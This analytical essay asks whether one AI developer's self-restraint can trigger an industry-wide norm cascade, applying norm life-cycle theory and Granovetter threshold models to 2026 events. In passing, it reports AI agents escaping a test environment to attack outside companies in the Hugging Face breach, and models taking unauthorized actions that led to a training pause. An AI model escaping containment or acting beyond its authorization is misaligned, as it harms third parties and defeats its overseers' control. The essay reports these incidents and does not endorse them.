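# Norm cascades and first movers: can one AI developer's refusal to build change what its industry expects?

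## What it means for one company to restrain itself

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. It can restrain itself by adding a safeguard, holding back a finished model, slowing its training, or declining to build a system it could build. The first mover is the company that adopts a restraint before any of its rivals. People disagree about what its restraint achieves. A rival may build the same thing a little later, so that nothing changes, or rivals, employees, customers and governments may revise their idea of what is acceptable, and the restraint may spread. Political scientists call this spread a norm cascade when it happens fast, with actors adopting the norm because others already have.

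Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects a rival to step in when one company holds back. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that one lab could pause at once but would accomplish much less than several labs together, because its pause "would change who the front-runner is" and little else. Anthropic's February 2026 policy on handling dangerous models warned that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least protected developers "would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework able to slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories accepted that no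 lab could realistically slow down alone.

Critics reply that this reasoning ignores the other effects of a pause. *A frontier AI company should shut down* takes this view to its extreme. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a milder step, a three-month pause that outsiders could verify. Its main evidence is Mythos, a model that Anthropic declined to release generally in April 2026 because it could find and exploit hidden software flaws. Governments took notice, and Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's federal office for information security, called for a German AI safety institute. The post attributes this reaction more to the decision to withhold the model than to its hacking ability. That is a guess, since both became public together, and Plattner's call is not evidence that a rival company held back. One commenter under the post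 gave a unilateral pause a very low chance of starting a cascade and pointed out that a company can use the tactic only once.

OpenAI objects on other grounds. In June 2026, it argued that no single lab should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A company could hold that view and still believe that its rivals would follow if it held back.

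### The replaceability argument

The belief that a rival will step in has a long history in ethics. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the philosopher Jonathan Glover, gives the example of a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. It would be better if nobody did the work, but someone else will take the post if you turn it down, so your refusal seems to make no difference. Applied to a company, the argument has three premises:

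1. If the first mover does not build a system, at least one rival has the means and the will to build an equivalent.
2. Rivals' conduct does not depend on the first mover's. They build the same systems, at the same speed and with the same safeguards, whether the first mover builds or refuses.
3. The value of a refusal is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it.

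The refusal is therefore worth almost nothing. If the rival is also more careless, as Anthropic argues, the refusal does harm.

Premise 3 is an ethical claim that some people reject. *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (MacAskill, 2014) considers objections from harm and from integrity to taking up a morally controversial career on such grounds. Premise 1 is a claim about rivals' resources, and the structure of the industry largely settles it. The dispute about norm cascades is over Premise 2, a factual claim about how companies respond to one another, which can be tested against the record of other industries and the events of 2026.

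If a company leaves the frontier, its rivals might move faster than they would have done had it stayed. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, criticised the simple comparison between a person and their replacement, because the replacement leaves a gap that someone else must fill, and so on down a chain. A company's departure starts a similar chain, as its engineers find other employers, its chips go to other users and its customers buy other models.

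Whether premise 2 is plausible for a calculating rival depends on the game the companies are playing. Axios called it a prisoner's dilemma, as people usually do, meaning that each side does best by racing whatever the other does. If that is right, premise 2 holds. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing for himself, doubts it in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. If yours builds it alone, the chance of human extinction is 50%; if the other builds it first, 60%; if neither rushes, 10%. If the other country rushes, you do better to rush too. But if it holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and a stronger position in the surviving world may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it has two stable outcomes, everyone racing or everyone slow.

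Carlsmith made up the numbers to show the logic, and he adds an important exception. A competitor who doesn't think the danger is real will rush regardless, so Premise 2 could be true of one rival and false of another in the same race.

Anthropic's own statements do not fit premise 2 very well. Favaro and Clark write that the company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so, which means its conduct depends on theirs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that rivals regularly copy its safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that "almost without fail" those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is an interested party's recollection, and he gives no count. The commentator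 Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some recruits name a practice because they want to fit in, which gives the other company a false idea of how much it matters.

In the same essay Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". This is consistent, because a rival may copy a practice that helps it hire and still ignore a pause that would make it lose the race. Whether rivals respond is therefore too broad a question to answer without naming the practice.

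### What counts as a norm

A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group should behave, which the group backs with approval and disapproval. Testing a model before release is a fair example among frontier developers. Zvi writes that the major labs already do it, that not doing it would be "insane", and that the same now goes for testing by third parties. Calling it "insane" is an example of such disapproval, although one commentator's scorn doesn't prove that the whole industry shares it.

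Several other things produce regular behaviour and are easy to confuse with a norm:

- A habit is something people do without any feeling that others ought to. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. A developer whose engineers still typed their own code would look slow, and nobody would call it irresponsible.
- A law has the state behind it, whatever the industry thinks. California's SB 53 is one. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for it, alongside the safety policy the company uses for itself.
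- A contract binds only its parties. When the US Secretary of War pressed Anthropic to accept "any legal use" of Claude, the quarrel was over terms between a supplier and a customer, and a settlement would have bound no other developer.
- An industry agreement binds, or at least commits, the companies that sign it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is a voluntary one. By Amodei's account it advocated steps like Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, outside experts with ongoing, employee-like access who check a developer's safety practice.

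A norm can start with one company, whereas an agreement needs willing rivals and a law needs a legislature. That is why norms interest people who have given up waiting for agreements or laws. A norm also avoids a legal obstacle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that some forms of coordination between competitors on the pace of AI are legally difficult and would need government support. A practice can also move from one of these categories to another. Anthropic committed unilaterally to embedded evaluators in September 2026, OpenAI matched the commitment, and Amodei wants governments to require it.

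A company can do something no one expects of it, or fail to do what others expect. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked outside companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training. Anthropic then disclosed a pause of its own, which *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traces to incidents with Anthropic's models. Two companies that have similar accidents may pause at about the same time even if neither feels obliged to. Stronger evidence of a norm would be a company pausing without an accident, or critics reproaching a company for not pausing.

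In the opposite case, companies publicly adopt a norm, by announcing it or signing up to it, but don't fully comply with it. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted embedded evaluators, but by December 2026, on Zvi's reading, neither was giving them the full employee-like access it had promised, partly to protect intellectual property. A Future of Life Institute report, which Axios covered in July in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. Anthropic came first in the institute's ranking with a C+.

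### Four degrees of restraint

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that by August 2026 all the frontier companies had settled on the word "pacing". Amodei defines it as leaving enough time to align and safeguard models, and says that it "does not mean halting" training. The word can cover acts that differ enormously in how much a company gives up, so it helps to separate them.

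Adding a safeguard is the least burdensome form of restraint. The company still builds and sells the model, but it tests more, blocks certain requests or lets outsiders inspect its work. This takes staff time and causes users some inconvenience, and having evaluators on site exposes trade secrets. Outsiders see the announcement immediately but can see little of what the company then does. Zvi complains that pre-release tests may have no real force, and a company's announcement isn't enough to show whether they do.

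Withholding a release costs more, because the company has paid for a model and forgoes some of the revenue and market share it could bring. The sacrifice is smaller than it looks, because the developer can still share the model selectively and use it internally. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, and one LessWrong commenter complained that these were among its biggest potential customers. In March 2026, before the public had heard of Mythos, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with it as without any AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. A company can therefore speed up its own research with a model it withholds from the public. Outsiders learn of a withheld model when the developer chooses to mention it, and Mythos was very visible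 because Anthropic publicised it.

Delaying training shrinks a developer's lead over its rivals. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead" when the company slows only as far as it can without falling behind. Delay is also the hardest kind of restraint to see from outside. Favaro and Clark point out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that the incentive to cheat quietly is enormous. OpenAI announced its delay, which Axios (2026) thought might be the first public example of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns, though OpenAI still planned to release the model. Anthropic's pause was not public at first. In mid-August 2026, the company was saying that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported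 that, about two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed in a blog post that it had paused some training too.

Refusing to build is the strongest form of self-restraint. The company gives up the system and everything it would have earned or learned from it. If the refusal covers frontier models in general, the company also gives up its place in the industry, which Carlsmith calls "dropping out of the race". Anthropic's policy lists losing the ability to do safety research among the drawbacks. Carlsmith partly disagrees, arguing that a company that drops out can keep publishing safety research and could put more of its resources into it, though from behind the frontier. Outsiders can see a refusal only if the company declares it, and even then they may wonder whether it could have built the system. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. In August 2026,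 Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping".

Acts of restraint vary widely in how much a company gives up and how visible they are, so a cascade in one is poor evidence that another will spread. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within days, but this took only a modest sacrifice, and everyone could see OpenAI make it. That is little guide to whether OpenAI would leave a system unbuilt because Anthropic had done so.

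### Who is near the frontier

The number of frontier developers depends on the definition. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judged in September 2026 that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate progress and that the rest will struggle to catch up. In June, Fortune (2026) also counted Google, xAI and Meta among the contenders. The Future of Life Institute grades at least seven developers, including DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. A reasonable working picture is two leaders with three other American companies behind them. Three of the main labs were also heading for stock-market listings in mid-2026, which would give them new shareholders to answer to if they slowed down.

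This matters a good deal for premise 1. With five or more capable companies, somebody will usually be able to build what one of them declines to build. But when only the leader can build a system, its refusal delays that system by roughly the length of its lead, even if no rival changes its behaviour.

When developers explain why they cannot stop, the lead they mention most is the one over China, and in 2026 observers disagreed about its size. Axios reported in July that American labs and policymakers feared ceding the frontier to China, where open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were "closing the gap". Alberto thought China too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western position, and Zvi puts the American lead higher than Amodei does. These are judgements, not measurements in months, and the difference between them is large in practice. The LessWrong proposal assumes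 that nobody could catch up much in three months. Amodei hopes that slowing down might yield an extra year or two, which a company acting alone could supply only if its lead were that long.

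## How a norm starts, spreads and settles

A developer's refusal to build a system delays it only by the length of the developer's lead, unless the refusal changes what other companies think they ought to do. The standard account of such changes comes from research on states. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a "life cycle" in which a norm emerges, cascades, and then settles so deeply that nobody argues about it. The paper generalises from other scholars' case studies and illustrates the stages with women's suffrage and the laws of war. It defines a norm as belonging to actors who share an identity, and uses that identity to explain why reluctant states give in.

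### The three stages

A norm emerges when a few people, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade states to accept a standard that most states don't yet hold. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker. After his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859, he helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, which sought a treaty protecting the wounded and those who treat them. Armies treated captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war, so Dunant and his colleagues had to convince commanders that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims.

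Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and they have to compete with the norms already in force. Some break those norms on purpose, as suffragettes did when they smashed the windows of government buildings and refused to pay taxes. Because people can suffer badly for doing this, Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain their actions without altruism, empathy or belief in the cause. In most cases, a new norm must also be written into international rules before it spreads widely, because the rules make clear what counts as a violation and how states can punish it together. Women's suffrage was an exception and started to cascade without such rules.

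Once enough states have accepted the norm, the cascade begins and others adopt it quickly, even without pressure at home. Finnemore and Sikkink think "contagion" is too passive a word for this, because governments that have adopted the norm praise those that follow and censure those that don't, sometimes with sanctions or rewards. Campaigners and international organisations also monitor compliance. The pressure works because governments care about belonging to a group, such as the liberal or European states, and adopting the norm has become part of what its members do. Finnemore and Sikkink name three motives. Governments want legitimacy, partly because their own citizens judge them by what other countries think of them. They also want to conform, and their leaders want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves.

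In the last stage, internalization, people follow the norm almost automatically. Few people now discuss whether women should vote, for example. Much of this comes from professional training, which teaches doctors, soldiers and economists what to value before they take up posts in government, and some comes from repetition.

| Stage | Who acts | Why | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs with an organisation behind them | Altruism, empathy, belief in the cause | Persuasion |
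| Cascade | States, international organisations, campaign networks | Legitimacy, conformity, esteem | Praise, censure, sanctions, monitoring |
| Internalization | Professions and the officials they train | Conformity, with little deliberation | Training, repetition, habit |

Women's suffrage, for example, spread slowly at first and then quickly. Finnemore and Sikkink date the norm's emergence to the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848. Over the roughly eighty years to 1930, twenty states gave women the vote, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. In the next twenty years about forty-eight more did so, including some that faced no such pressure.

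### When a norm tips

Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody had explained why norms tip or could predict when one would, and they offer two hypotheses they call tentative. One is that a norm rarely tips before about a third of all states have adopted it. Their first example is women's suffrage, which twenty states, roughly a third of the total, had adopted by 1930. Their second is the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which sixty states, again about a third, supported by May 1997. That December, by their count, 124 states signed up to the Ottawa treaty.

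The other hypothesis is that some states matter more than others. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they produced landmines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. Their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may have helped set off the cascade. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as with South Africa under Nelson Mandela, which influenced other African governments in particular. Not every critical state has to agree, though. The United States refused to support the treaty, and the norm cascaded anyway.

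The mine ban treaty spread without the United States, and Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, adds that Russia and China opposed it as well. Adoption cascaded, but three major military powers remained free to use the weapon. The ban could still do a lot of good, because each army that stops laying mines spares the people who would have stepped on them. Partial restraint in AI may not bring the same kind of benefit. If a single dangerous system could harm everyone, restraint by four developers would not protect anyone from a fifth that builds it. Almost every company able to build the system would then be critical, and the number of adopters would be a poor measure of success.

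Petrova, who studied the landmine treaty and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, also concludes that both cascades started earlier than existing theory predicts, and by a different route. Early joiners wanted to be seen as leaders and campaigners praised them for it, which mattered more at that stage than shaming laggards or copying peers. She also argues that a norm can take off because great powers oppose it. If she is right, a first mover can benefit from its restraint before a third of its peers have joined it, and a powerful opponent may help its cause.

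### Which norms succeed

Many norms never reach a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink collect several hypotheses about which ones do:

- States take up norms when they need approval. Governments whose legitimacy is shaky at home, or whose standing abroad is uncertain, should be the keenest adopters. One study they cite explains Japan's greater openness to refugee norms, compared with Germany's, by its insecurity about its role as a political leader.
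- Norms spread from states that others regard as successful. This may help explain why Western norms travel so well. It does not require the most powerful state to go first, since New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote well before Britain and the United States did.
- Clear, specific norms do better than vague ones. So do norms against bodily harm to innocent people, especially where the chain from cause to injury is short, and norms of equal legal opportunity. Norms against smoking gained force once people learned what second-hand smoke did to bystanders.
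- A new norm gains from resembling an old one. The ban on chemical weapons drew strength from an earlier ban on poison. Campaigners against "female circumcision" made little headway until they renamed it mutilation and tied it to violence against women.
- Wars and depressions discredit the ideas that people blame for them and make room for others.

These are hypotheses, and some conflict with other research. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, denies that the taboo's content explains it. In his view, chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that states have never banned.

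The conditions favour some restraints on AI over others. "Pacing" is vague, and the chain of causes leading to extinction is long and disputed. In the Hugging Face breach, the chain was short and the victim had no part in the test. On this reasoning, a norm against testing agents without proper containment should spread more easily than a norm against building a more capable model.

### From states to companies

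Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about states, and companies differ from them in ways that affect every stage.

A state cannot leave the international system, but a company can leave its industry or go bankrupt. This matters most for the strongest kind of restraint, refusing to build frontier models at all. In the model, a leader changes its peers' behaviour by changing what it means to be one of them. A developer that refuses entirely is no longer a frontier developer, so the remaining companies can treat its choice as an outsider's. If it holds back only one AI model, it stays in the group and can go on praising and criticising the others.

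The motives of the first stage, such as altruism and conviction, are also harder to find in a company. A government that acts out of conviction answers to voters, whereas a company's board answers to shareholders, who can sue or replace it if it gives up profits. Altruism may motivate a founder, but a company's restraint usually needs a commercial justification as well.

A third of five developers is fewer than two companies, so under the one-third claim a norm would tip as soon as one rival joined the first mover. That is very unlikely to be true of every norm, and models that give each actor its own numerical threshold suit small groups better.

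States' search for legitimacy carries over fairly well to companies, which seek it from employees, customers and regulators instead of citizens. Amodei's story about recruits who tell other companies why they chose Anthropic describes this pressure. It may be stronger on companies than on states, because an engineer can change employers more easily than a citizen can change countries. But companies, unlike states, are subject to governments, which can turn a company's norm into law or press the company to drop a restraint.

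Two bodies of research apply the life cycle model to companies, and they disagree about who starts a norm. Segerlund (2010), in *Making Corporate Social Responsibility a Global Concern*, uses it to trace the expectation that multinationals should protect human and labour rights, which she attributes to persistent advocacy by non-governmental organisations such as the Clean Clothes Campaign. She places the norm's emergence in the 1970s and its cascade in the 1990s, when new initiatives multiplied and activists targeted Nike, and sees only the beginnings of internalization after that. Companies in her account mostly respond to outside pressure, and the depth of their response is open to doubt. Zadek (2019), in *Corporate Redesign at a Tipping Point?*, judges that corporate responsibility made a difference but fell well short of changing what companies are for.

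A project at the Technical University of Darmstadt found that some companies help create norms as well as respond to them. Wolf and Schwindenhammer (2011), in *Vom Business Case zum Public Case?*, summarise and discuss the central results of the project's book, *The Role of Business in Global Governance* by Flohr, Rieth and colleagues. One of their examples is sustainability reporting. BASF, Ford, Shell and a few other companies voluntarily began publishing environmental and social reports. This created a new expectation and made it harder for companies to justify not reporting. From 1999, pioneering companies also tested the first draft of what became a global reporting standard. People hope for something similar from a restrained AI developer, although publishing a report costs far less than giving up a product.

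To gauge how common such companies are, the project also searched six voluntary initiatives, on matters such as bribery, money laundering and labour standards, for companies that had helped write or develop the rules. It found 256 with at least some involvement. Of these, 185 had been involved just once, and only ten, including Shell, Rio Tinto, Deutsche Bank and BP, had taken an active part in three or more initiatives.

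All ten operated under widely differing national regulations and attracted attention from campaigners across borders. Wolf and Schwindenhammer treat both as necessary conditions and add a third for joint action, that the initiative must be flexible. In their account, some companies act because a visible brand makes them vulnerable, and these prefer initiatives that preserve their autonomy, ideally without outside participants. Others act because they have learned from their home country or their own culture to share responsibility for public goods. Managers' morals can play a part, but Wolf and Schwindenhammer think the wish to do good while making a profit matters more.

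A company that wants to keep its freedom of action has little reason to champion a rule that takes much of it away, so the norms companies start are likely to be mild. Wolf and Schwindenhammer find a clear gap between the forms of self-regulation that are likely and those that are desirable. Helping to write rules also doesn't guarantee good conduct. Their article opens with the damage from the 2010 explosion on BP's Deepwater Horizon rig.

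Companies, unlike campaigners, can enforce standards by withholding contracts. Shell ends contracts with suppliers that break its code of conduct, or declines to sign them. Bartley's *Transnational Corporations and Global Governance* describes companies pushing standards on safety and human rights through their supply chains in this way. This works on firms that need the contract, which a rival developer doesn't.

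### Criticisms and replies

Sceptics question whether norms explain anything. *The Rules We Live By* describes the objection that an unchanging norm can't explain why people sometimes follow it and sometimes break it. The opposite mistake is to infer a norm from behaviour and then use it to explain that behaviour. Wikisum's *Finnemore and Sikkink*, an anonymous set of graduate notes, says the 1998 paper does this with slavery, where the evidence for the belief supporting the institution seems to be that the institution existed.

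Finnemore and Sikkink look for a norm in what governments say, separately from what they do, because norms lead people to justify themselves. When the United States explained why it had to go on using landmines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm it was not following. By this test, AI developers' readiness to explain why they cannot stop is evidence that some people expect them to, but the evidence is weak because a company may only be answering a journalist's question.

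Looking for justifications fails where a norm is strongest, because people don't justify what everyone takes for granted. Finnemore and Sikkink note that the journal they were writing in had published one article on gender or women in fifty years, and suggest that a well-internalized norm was the reason. Here they do infer the norm from the behaviour. *Norms in the Wild* proposes a different test, which is whether people's choices depend on one another.

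Other critics object to the model's neat sequence. Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, argue that it puts entrepreneurs only at the beginning, leaves domestic politics out of the later stages and assumes that a norm's meaning stays fixed once international rules contain it. The first complaint is partly unfair, because the 1998 paper describes the Red Cross teaching soldiers the rules and publicising violations long after the first Geneva Convention. Finnemore and Sikkink also say that the cycle need not run to completion, but they say less about norms that reverse. *Norms in the Wild* mentions white wedding dresses as a social norm that can revert to custom, and theories of norm decay now cover the subject at length.

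The complaint about meaning is the most serious for companies. In 2008, after a cyclone struck Myanmar and its government restricted foreign aid, the French foreign minister wanted to invoke the "responsibility to protect", a doctrine on when outsiders may act to protect a population. The United Nations' adviser on the doctrine, who also accepted the norm, called that a misapplication. Developers that agree to host embedded evaluators may likewise disagree about how much access the promise requires, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a developer's interpretation is sincere or merely convenient.

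The claim that domestic politics matters less once a norm starts to spread is harder to defend. The Wikisum notes raise the objection that a coalition that has won over its own government could then push it to press others, which would keep domestic pressure important at every stage. For a company, the equivalent would be its own staff, who still matter after rivals begin to follow.

Orchard and Wiener also describe opponents that Finnemore and Sikkink's original model barely mentions. In that model, a new norm competes mostly with older norms and ideas about interests, and only occasionally with an organised adversary. Orchard and Wiener's "antipreneurs" defend the existing state of affairs by disputing a new norm's claims and blocking precedents, as Russia has done with the responsibility to protect. Their "saboteurs" undermine norms that already exist. Among AI developers, the likely antipreneurs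 are the first mover's competitors, who would lose money if the norm spread.

Finally, the cases may have been chosen because they succeeded. Finnemore and Sikkink include one failure, the temperance movement. It shared many organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage but never reached a critical mass, and they suggest this was because its cause had less to do with protecting vulnerable groups. A single failure, explained afterwards, gives little to compare the successes with. The Darmstadt project has a similar weakness, because a condition that all ten leading companies share may be just as common among companies that did nothing. Testing the one-third claim would require listing the norms that a third of states had accepted and counting how many then stalled. Finnemore and Sikkink describe two that got that far, and both cascaded.

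## Thresholds and tipping points in an industry of a few companies

The one-third claim is about how many states have adopted a norm. In an industry of five or six companies, it matters more which ones have adopted it and what the others are waiting for. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) offers a way to analyze this. It models choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, whose advantages and disadvantages depend on how many others make each choice. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before the advantages of joining outweigh the disadvantages for that person. Granovetter calls someone with a threshold of zero an instigator, because they act before anyone else has. Someone who will never join has a threshold that the rest of the group cannot reach.

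Premise 2 of the replaceability argument says that rivals' conduct does not depend on the first mover's. For that to be true, every rival's threshold would have to be either zero or too high to be reached. Granovetter accepts that his model is of little interest in that case, and cites Max Weber's example of people in a street who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain, reacting to the rain and not to each other. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 may similarly have been responses to a shared cause rather than to each other.

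### One person in a crowd of a hundred

In Granovetter's example, each of a hundred people in a square will join a riot once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all hundred are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, nobody follows the instigator, and the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable people watching a madman, although the two crowds are almost identical.

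In general, let *r(t)* be the share of the crowd rioting at time *t*, and *F(x)* the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Everyone whose threshold has been reached joins in the next period, so *r(t+1) = F(r(t))*, and the riot stops growing when *r* reaches a value where *F(r) = r*.

The average threshold is therefore a poor guide to the outcome. Granovetter takes a hundred people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and changes only the spread. About six people riot when the standard deviation is just under 12.2, but nearly everyone does when it is just above, because a wider spread includes more people with the low thresholds needed to start a riot.

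Luck also matters. Suppose 1% of a city's people have each threshold from 0% to 99%, and crowds of a hundred form at random. About 37% of the crowds will contain no instigator, meaning nobody with a threshold of 0%. Another 14% will contain one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1%. So in about half the crowds, at most one person riots. The handful of companies at the frontier is a much smaller sample than a crowd of a hundred, and whether it includes one company willing to go first and another willing to go second may depend heavily on who happened to found them.

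A threshold describes behaviour, not belief. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think it was right to break the law but went along because refusing would have lowered their status. A developer may likewise copy a rival's safeguard without believing in it. It may also believe that the whole industry should slow down, yet never do so itself because too few rivals slow down first. A developer's threshold also depends on the costs and benefits of each act. OpenAI was the second company to promise embedded evaluators, so its threshold for that promise was probably one at most, but its threshold for stopping a training run could be five.

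### Support that nobody has shown

Nobody can observe a person's threshold before that person acts, and people may also hide their opinions. In *Now out of Never*, the economist Timur Kuran uses this to explain why Eastern Europe's 1989 revolutions surprised everyone, including the participants. People who despised their governments pretended otherwise, misleading each other about the chances of an uprising. The governments looked invincible, but open opposition could grow very fast once enough people lost their fear. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies the same reasoning to social norms, which can collapse quickly when many people obey them but privately dislike them.

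If several AI chief executives would privately prefer to slow down but say nothing for fear of their investors, the first company to slow down publicly shows them that they are not alone and makes it safer for them to say so. That is easier than persuading them to change their minds. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition is some evidence of hidden support among employees. There is much less evidence about boards, which decide whether to slow down.

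A norm cascade works only if others can see the restraint. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a teaching page on Kuran's work, ranks people by the number of fellow dissidents they need to see before they will speak out. Granovetter makes a similar point about villages where women adopt birth control secretly. Enough women may have adopted it to meet many of their neighbours' thresholds, but those neighbours don't know this and so do nothing. Likewise, in the weeks before Anthropic disclosed its training pause, a rival waiting for one more company to pause had no reason to do so itself.

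### Six developers

Suppose an industry has six developers, A to F, and each has a threshold for adopting some restraint, such as withholding models above a certain level of capability. The numbers are invented. In the second case, only B's threshold differs.

| Developer | Threshold, first case | Restrains? | Threshold, second case | Restrains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | Yes | 2 | No |
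| C | 2 | Yes | 2 | No |
| D | 3 | Yes | 3 | No |
| E | 4 | Yes | 4 | No |
| F | 6 | No | 6 | No |

In the first case, A goes first, B follows because one other company has acted, and C, D and E follow in turn. F would need to see six restrained rivals and has only five, so it never joins. In the second case, B and C each wait for two others to act, so no company joins A. The average threshold is only slightly higher in the second case, 2.8 rather than 2.7, though an observer might conclude from the outcomes that the industry there cares much less about safety.

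A first mover does not know its rivals' thresholds this precisely. Suppose A believes the first case is right but gives each of the four followers only a 70% chance of acting when its turn comes, independently of the others. The chance that all four follow is then 0.7⁴, or about 24%. There is a 30% chance that nobody follows, and on average about 2.8 companies, including A, end up restrained. Even if each follower had a 90% chance of acting, all four would follow only about two-thirds of the time. Independence is a strong assumption, though. If one frightening accident decided the matter for all four, the chance that they all follow would be 70%.

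The chain can also run backwards. Say five developers are restrained, as in the first case, and B starts building again. E now sees three restrained companies instead of four, so it resumes too. D then sees only two and resumes, and C sees only one and does the same, which leaves A alone again. Granovetter calls this a reverse bandwagon. If E had been the first to resume, the other four would have carried on, because none of them was relying on E. So the companies that join early, when restraint still looks marginal, do the most damage if they leave later.

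The model also assumes that a company that joins once enough others have will stay in as more join. Granovetter's counterexample is a restaurant, which puts off diners when it is nearly empty and again when it is packed. Similarly, a developer might hold back when two rivals do, to protect its reputation, but start building again when four do, because the only company still building would have the market to itself. If some companies behave this way, the number of restrained developers may rise and fall without settling. The model also leaves out rivals that speed up as soon as the first mover slows down.

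### Pledges that take effect together

The second case fails because B and C are waiting for each other. Each is willing to restrain itself if the other does, since it would then see two restrained companies. A conditional pledge, in which a company promises to restrain itself if a stated number of others do the same, avoids this problem.

Suppose all six developers give a trustee their pledges, with the raised thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The trustee looks for the largest group in which every member's condition is met. F can't be in that group because it requires six other restrained companies and there are only five others. Each of the remaining five would have four other restrained companies in the group, which is enough to meet all their conditions, so all five restrain themselves on the same day. This would work even if A's threshold were 1 and the industry had no instigator.

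If B promises to hold back only after two others have done so, it has just announced its threshold, and the industry remains stuck with A alone. The trustee has to count promises and give them all the same starting date. Pledges also can't create support that doesn't exist. If C, D and E each insisted on five others, F's absence would keep all three out, and B would have only A, one short of the two it requires. Because the five still depend on one another, a secret breach by B would unravel the arrangement as before, so the parties would need some way of checking that promises are kept.

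*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a post on an AI safety forum, proposes trying this with employees. Researchers would promise to stop working on making models more capable for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier lab signed. Until that condition was met, a website would keep the names secret and publish only the number of signatories at each lab, without identifying the lab. This would reveal hidden support in the way Kuran's argument requires, and the post claims that the tallies would have some value even if the walkout never happened.

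The condition is very demanding because the proposal requires N signatures from *each* lab on its provisional list of seven, which includes Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. If too few people signed at one lab, the pledge would not take effect at any of them. In the six-developer example, such a pledge would never take effect, because F never joins. But a looser condition might not achieve much. One commenter estimated that the labs they trusted least were two to five months behind the leader, and concluded that a year-long pause would need staff at xAI to take part.

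Signing the pledge would be risky too. Employees could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. According to the post, there seems to be no risk-free way to confirm that someone works at a lab without the employer finding out. The post also proposes first surveying researchers on whether they would sign any version of the pledge.

Companies could make such pledges themselves, though Amodei has raised doubts about whether competitors can legally coordinate their pace. Anthropic came close in June 2026, when it argued for a coordinated pause. But it didn't say how many other companies would have to join, so a rival can't tell whether Anthropic is more like B, which needs two others, or F.

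### What rivals see when the first mover has gone

Granovetter lists people entering or leaving a group among the most obvious ways its thresholds can change. If A shuts down instead of staying in business and withholding its models, each rival goes from seeing one restrained company among five others to seeing none among four.

This removes far more than one company's example. In the first case, the number of developers that hold back falls from five to none. B needed one restrained rival and now has none, so the cascade never starts. Pledges can't fix this. If B, C, D and E pledged together, each would have only three restrained rivals, and E needs four. Without E, D has two and needs three. Without D, C has one and needs two. Without C, B has none.

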